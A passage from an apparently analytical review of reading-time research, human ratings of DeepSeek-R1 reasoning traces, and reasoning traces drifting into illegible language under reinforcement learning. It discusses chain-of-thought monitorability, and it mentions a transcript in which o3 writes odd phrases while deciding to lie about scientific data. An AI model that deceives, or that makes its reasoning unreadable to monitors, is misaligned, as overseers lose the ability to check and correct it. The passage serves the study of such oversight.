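| Model for the text's subject | 83.6 | 114.5 | 145.4 |
| Model for the reader's subject | 85.8 | 154.6 | 175.8 |

Matching the model to the reader rather than the text gave a significantly better fit for the two later measures but not for first-pass time. Both methods use the same model when students read about their own subject, so the advantage must come from the novices. For them, the model that predicted the text less well gave more useful surprisals. Škrjanec and Demberg chose the amount of training that worked best for matching the reader, but this probably matters little, because the fit of the text-matched surprisals hardly changed with training.

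Their models also showed inverse scaling as training on the specialist subject continued. When they retrained all of a model's parameters, the fit was best after 256 of 16,384 steps for first-pass time and after about 1,024 for the later measures. Choosing a model by the reader's field of study comes close to what Cotterell asks for, since the field is known independently of reading times, but they still used reading times to determine the amount of training.

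### Fast, slow and less fluent readers

Surprisal also predicts some people's reading better than others'. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) divided readers into three groups by speed and examined their reading times on verbs. The correlation between neural models' predictions and reading times was 0.15 to 0.22 for the fastest third, compared with 0.36 to 0.40 for the others. People with high working memory read faster and more accurately, but the models fit them worst. Škrjanec and Demberg cite a similar finding by Haller and colleagues (2024) that surprisal predicted reading less accurately for people who scored high on psychometric tests.

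*STRUCTURALCOST* suggests that efficient readers combine words in a way that surprisal doesn't capture. A simpler explanation is that fast readers' times vary less from word to word. The same amount of random variation would then lower the correlation between their times and surprisal, even if fast and slow readers had identical expectations.

Slower readers saved more time on a second reading. In Meiri and Berzak's data, speed on the first reading accounted for 45% of the variation in time saved without the question and 52% with it. First-reading comprehension scores did not predict the saving. Some of the relationship with speed is unavoidable, because slow readers have more time to save, and anyone who was unusually slow the first time would probably speed up anyway.

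Among people reading in a second language, vocabulary seems to make only a small difference to which layers of a model best predict reading times. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* compared 276 learners of English with large vocabularies and 228 with small ones, using 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters. In 10 of the 12 models, the layers that best predicted first-pass time were slightly deeper for the learners with small vocabularies. This may be because these learners rely more on context to recognize words. But the average shift was only 2.4% of a model's depth, about two layers out of 80, and one small model accounted for 40% of the total shift. For total fixation time, the difference almost disappeared.

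### One score for many readers

In the German textbook passages, which subject appears easier depends on the model. The table gives perplexities from the 2023 study and the students' scores on comprehension questions.

| | Biology passages | Physics passages |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, general model | 27.2 | 24.4 |
| Perplexity, biology model | 25.9 | 26.4 |
| Perplexity, physics model | 31.7 | 21.0 |
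| Correct answers, biology students | 53% | 25% |
| Correct answers, physics students | 39% | 33% |

The physics passages are more predictable under the general model, but both biology and physics students understood the biology passages better. This may be because the physics questions were harder. Comparing the two groups on the same passages avoids that problem. Biology students scored 14 percentage points higher than physics students on the biology passages and 9 points lower on the physics passages, so no single predictability score per passage could be right for both groups.

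A single score for all readers has to assume a particular reader, and a general model is a poor stand-in for most of them. It has more knowledge of physics than a biologist but less of the specialist vocabulary than a physicist, and it retains every sentence in its context window. Anyone scoring reasoning for human reviewers would first have to decide who the reviewers are, then choose a model with similar knowledge. They would also have to prevent the model from lowering the score by copying earlier text, for example by scoring each passage separately. But the model would then lack the gist of earlier steps, which a reviewer remembers.

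## People rate the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1

Most of the texts in the reading experiments came from journalists, novelists and textbook authors, who wrote them for other people to read. People who review AI reasoning also have to read traces that a model produces on the way to an answer, and the model's developers mostly care whether that answer is right. Several research groups have tested how people handle these traces, often using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 whose developer lets users see the full trace.

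### Long, repetitive and full of second thoughts

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens per mathematics question for a small model trained to imitate R1. At a quarter of a second per token, reading a trace of that length would take about an hour.

Much of the length comes from checking. Felder and colleagues had another model sort the steps of three R1 traces by purpose. Checking or refining earlier work made up 65% of the steps for a problem about how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, and 88% for a question about the number of years between two historical events. In another example, R1 works out that Betty is 5 dollars short of the price of a wallet. It then recalculates each amount, rereads the question and sets up an equation, and gets 5 dollars every time.

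Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users who had examined a trace containing errors. Several complained about length and repetition, and four could not connect premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or corrected itself. But one found the repetition useful and looked for errors in the repetitive passages.

### Four kinds of trace

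Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people to rate four kinds of trace: R1's own traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of R1's reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of that reasoning, and traces from a simple program that filled in a template. Each kind had 25 raters, and every rater saw five examples. Each example contained dated facts about a person, a question about which of them overlapped in time with another, a model's answer, and one trace.

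One question was which position the French politician Gilbert Collard held while a member of the European Parliament. The companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), prints the traces. R1's trace is about 320 words long. It lists two facts that fit, party membership and the post of general secretary, and alternates between them before settling on the second because the question is about a single position. It also dismisses an entry listing Collard as an Anglican bishop as a probable data error. The program's 40-word trace names the type of overlap and quotes the fact about the general secretary.

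Raters answered on scales from 1 to 5. High scores are good in the first four rows and bad in the last three.

| Average rating | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
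| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's traces scored worst on every scale, and the difference from the program's traces was statistically significant each time. Their scores for following the reasoning were still above the midpoint, so raters found R1's traces more tiring than incomprehensible.

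Bhambri and colleagues also trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of trace together with the correct answers. Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except the larger Qwen model. The program's traces, which people mostly rated highest, were among the worst for training. A developer who chooses traces for their effect on accuracy may therefore end up with ones that people dislike reading.

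### What the ratings can support

The study's abstract and method section give 100 participants in four groups, but its introduction gives 125 in five. The fifth group may have rated the deliberately incorrect traces that the companion paper prints beside the other kinds, but neither paper reports ratings for them. Both papers call the reported ratings medians, but they are presumably averages, because the median of 25 whole-number answers is always a whole number. The average of 25 such answers still can't be 4.65, the figure given for mental demand, because the nearest possible values are 4.64 and 4.68. With 26 raters 4.65 is possible, so the groups may have differed slightly in size.

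None of this would eliminate the gap of more than two points between R1 and the program. The comparison with summaries and explanations is less certain, because the reported tests found no significant difference in mental demand even though the averages differ by more than 1.7 points on a five-point scale. A gap that large should be easy to detect with groups of this size, so either the averages or the tests may contain an error. It is also unclear which model wrote the R1 traces. The companion paper labels its examples as the output of models after training, so raters may have seen a smaller model's imitation of R1.

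The four kinds of trace differ in length and content as well as style. In the Collard example, R1's trace is eight times as long as the program's, and the length alone could explain much of the extra effort. The program's trace is easy to follow partly because it contains so little. Unlike R1's, it doesn't explain why the other positions are wrong, which someone checking the answer might want to know. The ratings also record only impressions. Bhambri and colleagues did not time the reading, test comprehension or ask anyone to find a mistake.

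The study did not measure perplexity either, so it does not establish that the R1 traces people found hard to read had low perplexity. They probably had fairly low perplexity, since their sentences are ordinary, grammatical English. The program's traces might have even lower perplexity, because they repeat the same formula, or higher perplexity, because the formula is stilted. A brief literature search found no study that compares the perplexity of reasoning traces with people's reading times or comprehension. The studies it returned all used ordinary texts.

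### The same steps in a different layout

Experiments on layout offer indirect evidence, because a new layout can make a trace easier to use without changing the wording its perplexity depends on. Felder and colleagues gave 18 people three R1 traces, one as plain scrolling text and two as diagrams. The diagrams grouped the steps into labeled phases with short summaries, and readers could click to see the original text.

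Participants rated the tasks 4 out of 7 for ease with plain text and 5 or 6 with the diagrams. Their summaries of R1's strategy typically scored 1 out of 2 with plain text and 1.5 with either diagram. One participant compared the plain trace to "a book without chapters". Estimates of how much of the trace was checking were typically off by about 15 percentage points with plain text and by almost nothing with the diagrams, which displayed the answer. Reading times did not differ significantly. Nearly everyone judged R1's final answers correctly in every format, since the problems were easy. The diagrams also added summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so layout was not the only difference.

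In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well 125 students found errors in reasoning. Each student checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, and nine of the solutions contained a planted error. One group read the reasoning as plain text. The others saw the same reasoning as text revealed step by step with colored numbers, as lines of code, or as a graph of connected quantities.

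| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Step-by-step text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, so the second is the better measure. Students scored significantly higher on it with all three new formats than with plain text, while the differences in time were not significant. The step-by-step version is the most relevant here because it kept the prose. Students found 13 percentage points more of the errors in it than in plain text, and a perplexity score for that prose would not have shown the improvement. But these solutions had only four to seven steps, far fewer than a typical R1 trace.

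### Liking a format and finding its errors

Making a reasoning trace easier to use doesn't always help people check it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write its reasoning as self-contained steps. Each step stated its goal, assumptions and result, and readers could click to see which earlier steps it used. A control group received ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The 80 participants each checked solutions to four school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong, and could point out errors so that the model would try again.

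| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

People rated the new format significantly higher for ease and usefulness, but they judged and corrected the solutions less well with it, though not significantly so. The correction figures come from only 13 and 24 people, because the rest never recognized a wrong solution. Schröppel suggests that length may have canceled the benefit. The model's output was about three times as long as usual, partly because of formatting tags and partly because each step had to repeat its context. Both groups' accuracy in judging solutions was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, even though most adults could solve such problems themselves.

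In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for planted errors in short GPT-5 traces. The traces averaged about four steps and were written in six formats. These four formats show the contrast best.

| Format | Chosen as favorite | Planted error located | False alarms on correct traces | Ease of understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
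| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |
| A general template, then filled in | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 |

The format people liked most was among the worst for locating errors. Ease ratings matched performance better, since people found plain reasoning easiest to understand and located the most errors in it. But they also located nine in ten errors in the subproblem format, which they found fairly hard to understand. These percentages come from few judgments because each participant checked each format for errors only once. The lowest and highest false-alarm rates probably represent 2 of 26 and 5 of 24 judgments. The formats also didn't all contain the same errors. In questions about facts, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the subproblem and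 template formats.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. Higher trust went with fewer detected errors. A reviewer who calls a trace clear and convincing may therefore just agree with its conclusion.

The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025, and most of the problems are school arithmetic or simple factual questions. We don't know how well people can check a late-2026 model's trace on a research problem, but there is no obvious reason it would be easier.

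### Which sentence did the model need?

Following what a trace says is easier than working out how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested the latter in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using traces from R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence. They then showed 80 university graduates a later sentence with four earlier ones and asked them to pick the only one it depended on.

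The graduates were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. On the half of the questions where most participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right 40% of the time.

In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate sentence states the number of sprints and the distance, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," which seems to add nothing. The original problem also gives the distance, so the model could still find it after the first candidate was deleted. When the "Hmm" sentence was deleted, the model began a different remark about what to find first.

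The test therefore partly measures whether people can predict a model's phrasing, and someone could follow all of James's arithmetic and still fail it. Repetition also makes the test harder, because deleting a fact that appears twice may change nothing. But a reviewer who spots a dubious sentence in a trace often needs to know whether the answer depended on it, and these results suggest that reading the trace, however fluent, won't reliably tell them. Participants did better on R1's traces (38%) than on Qwen-3's (21%), so the difficulty varies considerably between models even on simple problems.

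## Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language under reinforcement learning

The R1 traces that people found tiring were written in ordinary sentences, but researchers have also published traces from other models that hardly anyone can read. The main suspected cause is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a correct final answer but does not directly reward the wording of its reasoning.

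### A reward that ignores the wording

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model this way. The model wrote 16 attempts at each mathematics question. An attempt earned one point for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. Training then raised the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above the average for that question, and lowered it for attempts that scored below.

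A token therefore gets credit for appearing in a successful attempt, whether or not it helped. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, and three of those four happen to contain a stray "illusions" while only one of the 12 wrong ones does, training makes "illusions" more probable in similar places. Over many questions most such accidents should cancel out, but the reward doesn't correct the ones that remain. An odd phrase can also spread because it helps, for example as shorthand for a longer thought.

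Earlier training on human text helps keep the wording of a model's reasoning close to ordinary language. Developers also often add a penalty, usually based on the KL divergence, that discourages the model from moving too far from an earlier version. Tang and colleagues used such a penalty in the first stage of training but removed it later.

### Traces that hardly anyone can follow

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints part of a GPT-5 trace from an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The trace includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by "Now final code steps". Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* describes a transcript from Apollo Research and OpenAI in which OpenAI's o3 wrote of "synergy customizing illusions" as it decided to lie about scientific data.

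A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes a longer version that begins "disclaim disclaim". The commenter argues that an efficient style would be unlikely to repeat a word, so o3's style probably drifted because nothing constrained it. This is plausible, although repeating a word might also give the model more steps for computation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives another example, from Claude Mythos 5. Near the end of training, Mythos began solving a card puzzle in understandable language that "gradually becomes incomprehensible", according to the passage that NashTech quotes. A fragment in Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* has card symbols joined by arrows, the word "FULL", three skulls and a long scream. Someone who knew the puzzle could perhaps decode the card moves, and Belshaw considers the fragment closer to compression than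 to a language.

People tend to publish the strangest traces, so these examples don't show how common the problem is. Jose (2025) tried to measure this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. According to nostalgebraist's blog post *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored every trace for illegibility. The average score was 4.30, and about a fifth of the traces scored 7 or more.

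R1's weights are public, so many companies run their own copies. Jose's requests had all gone to one of these companies, Targon. nostalgebraist repeated the test with Jose's code but used a different company, Novita.

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

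On the questions where Jose's traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of the answers were wrong, compared with 48% for the same questions on Novita. So Targon's copy was probably faulty, though DeepSeek no longer offers an official copy to check this against. Jose replied that the argument was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims.

Jose still finds some of the other results interesting, including signs that models use illegible text. Sullivan and Koller report that in one of these results, removing the illegible passages made performance considerably worse. But when Jose generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall relation to correctness. The R1 figures are thus poor evidence of how often reinforcement learning makes reasoning unreadable. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing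 the behavior in open models. A faulty copy is less likely to explain the GPT-5, o3 and Mythos traces, because the developers run those models themselves.

### Drift as a divergence from human language

Sullivan and Koller set out to show that reinforcement learning alone can cause language drift. They imagine that for every question there is a distribution of the traces and answers that people would write. A model's drift is the KL divergence from this human distribution to the model's own, averaged over questions:

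drift = average over questions of Σ P_human × log₂ (P_human / P_model)

The sum runs over every possible pair of trace and answer. Drift is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people would write. Nobody knows the human distribution, so nobody can calculate the drift of a real model, but the definition is enough to prove three theorems.

1. Reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift. Take the correct answer to each question and the trace that people would be least likely to write, and shift the model's probability towards that pair. The expected reward never falls below its starting value, while every other trace's probability shrinks towards zero and the drift grows without limit.
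2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example traces, has a ceiling on drift. The model has to keep giving the examples reasonable probability, and the examples are a fixed distance from human language.
3. Any limit on drift also limits the reward. The best possible model always answers correctly, so it gives wrong answers a probability of zero. People sometimes answer wrongly, so by this measure the best model has drifted infinitely far.

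Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers cannot keep the reasoning of the most capable models easy to monitor without harming performance.

### Infinite drift in clear English

The proofs are valid, but this measure also grows when a model's output merely becomes less varied. For example, it grows if people explain a solution in two equally clear ways, each half the time, and training makes a model favor one of them.

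| Probability of the neglected explanation | Drift |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits |
| 1 in a million | 9.0 bits |
| 1 in a trillion | 18.9 bits |

Drift can be unbounded even when everything the model writes is clear. The proof of the first theorem would also work with the most natural human trace in place of the least natural one, because the drift comes from the other traces losing their probability. Reinforcement learning doesn't penalize gibberish, but that follows directly from a reward that ignores the trace.

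The third theorem has the same weakness. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 80% of the time, and a model writes correct and incorrect solutions just as people do but is correct more often. At 99.9% accuracy its drift is 1.3 bits, and at 99.9999% it is 3.3 bits. Perfect accuracy would require infinite drift, but a model limited to 1.3 bits would still get 99.9% of the possible reward. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steeply drift rises with reward on real tasks.

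They also acknowledge that the third theorem can hold even if the traces don't change. But they argue that on problems people can't solve, a model that kept writing human traces would have to give correct answers after faulty reasoning, so its words would no longer have their ordinary meaning. The model could instead write sound reasoning that people would rarely think of but can follow once they see it, as they follow a proof in a textbook. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that readable reasoning lowers performance.

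Sullivan and Koller cite evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that mixed Chinese and English in its traces. When its developers penalized the mixing, the traces became more readable but the model performed worse. This result covers only one kind of restriction in one model.

Supervised fine-tuning can also move a model far from ordinary language, since a model that learns from unreadable examples will write unreadable traces. Sullivan and Koller note that a particular fine-tuned model can drift further than one trained by reinforcement learning. Their theorems concern the drift that training permits, and they cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model.

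*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La et al., 2025) reports that models became less varied during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. As training continued, the model became less likely to produce the solutions that the base model had written. If the base model stands in for human language, this is drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense. Yet the trained model's own solutions became more predictable to the base model, because they were concentrated on the ways of answering that the base model was already most likely to use. On one benchmark, a Qwen model that had reasoned partly in code gradually switched to prose, which most people would presumably find easier to read.

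### What a reference model's perplexity measures

A reference model's perplexity on the trained model's writing can fall while drift rises, because drift depends on how probable human writing is under the trained model.

Let q(w) be the probability that the writer chooses w as the next token, and r(w) the probability that the reference model gives it. The average surprisal of the writer's text under the reference model, known as the cross-entropy, is

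Σ q(w) × log₂ [1 / r(w)]

The logarithm splits into two parts:

log₂ [1 / r(w)] = log₂ [1 / q(w)] + log₂ [q(w) / r(w)]

Averaging each part over the writer's choices gives

cross-entropy = writer's entropy + divergence of the writer from the reference model

The entropy measures how varied the writer's choices are. The divergence is the number of extra bits needed because the reference model assigns different probabilities to those choices. Perplexity is two raised to their sum, so text from very different writers can have the same perplexity. For example, if the reference model assigns equal probability to 32 next words, the perplexity is 32 whether the writer always picks the same one of them or picks evenly among them.

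| Writer's habit | Entropy | Divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 32 words equally often | 5 bits | 0 bits | 32 |
| Uses only four of them, equally often | 2 bits | 3 bits | 32 |
| Always uses the same one | 0 bits | 5 bits | 32 |

The first writer matches the reference model exactly, and the other two have narrower habits that the model doesn't predict. Even the divergence doesn't show whether the four favorite words form a clear, consistent vocabulary or a private code.

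Training that makes a model less varied lowers its entropy, which can hide a growing divergence from the reference model. If entropy falls from 5 bits to 1.5 while divergence rises from 0 to 2.5, their sum drops from 5 bits to 4 and the perplexity from 32 to 16. A developer watching only perplexity would see the traces become more predictable and miss that their wording was moving away from the reference model's.

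Developers can separate the two parts, entropy and divergence, because they know their own model's probabilities. The writer's average surprisal for its own text estimates its entropy. If a large sample of traces averages 5 bits per token under the reference model and 2 under the writer, the divergence is about 3 bits per token. If the two models use different tokens, the developer has to compare totals for whole traces instead. Outsiders usually lack the writer's probabilities.

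In this direction, the divergence hardly penalizes a lack of variety. If a model always gives the same one of two equally common explanations, it diverges from people by only 1 bit for the whole trace, whereas under Sullivan and Koller's measure the divergence is infinite. The model's entropy also falls by 1 bit, so its perplexity doesn't change.

### Three small models and grade-school mathematics

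Drift cannot be calculated, so Sullivan and Koller used legibility as a substitute. They trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with written solutions. They trained each model five times to imitate the written solutions and five times by reinforcement learning on the final answer.

They then cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models received each fragment without the problem and guessed which answer it was leading to. A guess counted as successful if it matched the trace writer's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Readers should guess the answer sooner if a trace is easy to follow.

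| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| After imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Legibility difference | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

A negative difference means that the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from imitation. The difference was negative for Llama and Gemma, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, but not for Qwen.

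They attribute the contrast to how new the task was for each model. Before training, the models often answered a question and then kept writing new questions and answers. The first row counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was correct, but training rewarded only a correct last answer. Qwen could therefore make about two thirds of its gain by learning to stop after answering, without changing how it reasoned. Llama and Gemma rarely solved the problems at first, so they had to discover new ways of reasoning, which brought new wording.

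This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Only one of the three models, Qwen, already knew the task, and it differs from the others in many other ways. Training a single model on both familiar and unfamiliar problems would be a better test. The study also had no human participants, and because the imitation traces copy human solutions, its readers may simply have found that style more familiar.

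The legibility differences are areas under a curve across the ten cutoffs, and Sullivan and Koller don't give their units. Each difference is probably the sum of the gaps at each cutoff, in which case −0.24 means readers guessed the answer about 2.5 percentage points less often on average. The gap would be larger in the later fragments, since readers can rarely guess an answer from less than half of a trace.

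In a second test, the readers were other runs of the same model with the same type of training. The differences were −0.17 for Llama, −0.09 for Gemma and 0.56 for Qwen. Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than runs trained by imitation, which suggests that the language of each reinforcement-learning run had drifted in a different way. If so, a monitor trained on the same data as the model it monitors might still misread that model's reasoning.

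### Ordinary words, different meanings

The Llama and Gemma traces contain nothing like "Ear illusions", but some of their ordinary words no longer seem to refer to the usual things. In one problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100 and gives new customers a 30% discount. The question is how much the grooming costs. Llama's imitation trace subtracts the $30 discount from $100 and gets $70. After reinforcement learning, Llama makes the same calculation but writes that "The total cost of the dog is $100" and that this falls to $70 after the discount, although the problem gives no price for the dog. It calls the $70 the cost of the grooming only in its last sentence.

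Other traces that Sullivan and Koller print contain similar substitutions.

| Model | Phrase in the trace | Number given | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | total cost of the dog | $100 | the price of grooming |
| Llama | total number of customers who bought 2 DVDs | 4 | the DVDs that two customers bought |
| Gemma | Lily's total friends | 100 | twice Lily's 50 friends |

All three traces reach the correct answer. In the two Llama traces, "total" seems to mean whatever quantity the model has just worked out. The Gemma trace may contain an ordinary mistake that happened to lead to the right number. Sullivan and Koller describe such examples as anecdotal. Evidence that a word's meaning had shifted would have to show the model using it in the same new sense across many problems.

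Perplexity is poorly suited to detecting this. A reference model would probably assign fairly low surprisal to the sentence about "the total cost of the dog", because the phrase is of a common kind and both the dog and the $100 appear in the problem. Surprisal might be higher at "2 × 2 = 4" after a phrase about the number of customers, but, as with garden-path sentences, this would barely change the average over a long text. Someone who knows the problem can work out what Llama's wording was supposed to mean, but that would be much harder in a trace of thousands of words with several costs to keep apart.

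### Readable traces from a trillion-parameter model

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning can stay readable even when a model is trained on unfamiliar problems with outcome-based rewards. They trained a base model on competition mathematics without human-written traces. Early attempts with standard methods produced badly structured, repetitive traces, but the final version spontaneously divided its reasoning into labeled steps. On 90 competition problems, an AI judge usually found its traces easier to follow than those of four other large models.

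Tang and colleagues did more than reward correct answers. After the first stage, with its KL penalty, they collected the shortest correct traces, had the model remove redundant parts, and retrained the base model on the result. They didn't select traces for clear wording, but shorter traces are often easier to follow. On problems that all five models solved, their model averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others. The judge may have favored this brevity or the step labels, and Tang and colleagues didn't ask people to read the traces.

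### A rubric and a weaker reader

Perplexity is only one way to check reasoning automatically. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score reasoning traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. A trace is legible if the user who asked the question can follow it, and it has full coverage if it contains all the reasoning that user would need to reach the answer. They scored only traces from correct answers to difficult problems, where a model probably needs its trace.

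To check the scores, the researchers damaged good traces. Encoding the text, translating it into an invented language or replacing words with grammatical nonsense reduced legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing reasoning steps reduced coverage but often left legibility high. Undamaged traces from five models, including R1, scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage.

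R1's 99% legibility score fits nostalgebraist's results better than Jose's original results. But most of the highly illegible traces in Jose's data ended in wrong answers, and Emmons and colleagues' method would have excluded those traces.

The coverage score can detect a missing step, which perplexity would largely miss because the remaining sentences are about as predictable as before. The legibility score also penalizes a fluent Chinese trace written for an English-speaking user, whereas a multilingual reference model might assign it low perplexity. But when nearly every trace gets full marks, the rubric can't show small changes. Perplexity could show a gradual change in wording between training stages, and the individual surprisals would show which words had changed. Perplexity also doesn't depend on how a judge interprets the instructions. Jose, for example, received feedback that GPT-4o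 had given inflated illegibility scores to some traces that were merely hard to follow.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a weaker model can use a stronger one's reasoning. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They then gave two small models progressively longer parts of the correct traces and had them try to finish the problems. A trace scored higher the more often the small models succeeded, on average, across its partial versions.

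The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh of the twelve on this measure. More accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful traces (a correlation of −0.39). Longer traces tended to score better, and a trace can score well just by stating the answer early, but the rankings stayed broadly similar when Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length or used only the text before the answer first appeared.

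Small models then judged whether complete traces were correct. On mathematics problems with planted errors, models whose traces scored higher for usefulness received fewer false alarms. The correlation between the usefulness score and the share of flagged traces that really were wrong was 0.90. On science questions, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because checking a scientific claim takes knowledge that the small models lack.

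The weak-reader test can detect skipped steps and perhaps shifted meanings, because a reader that takes "the cost of the dog" literally may reach the wrong answer. But it can miss strange wording that other models understand. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026), which Sullivan and Koller cite, describes compressing text into a form that models can read but people can't. Such text would probably have high perplexity under a reference model, so perplexity could detect it. Perplexity also works on any text, whereas the weak-reader test needs problems with known answers.

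Roytburg and colleagues didn't test human readers. R1's traces came third in their ranking, although people had found such traces tiring.
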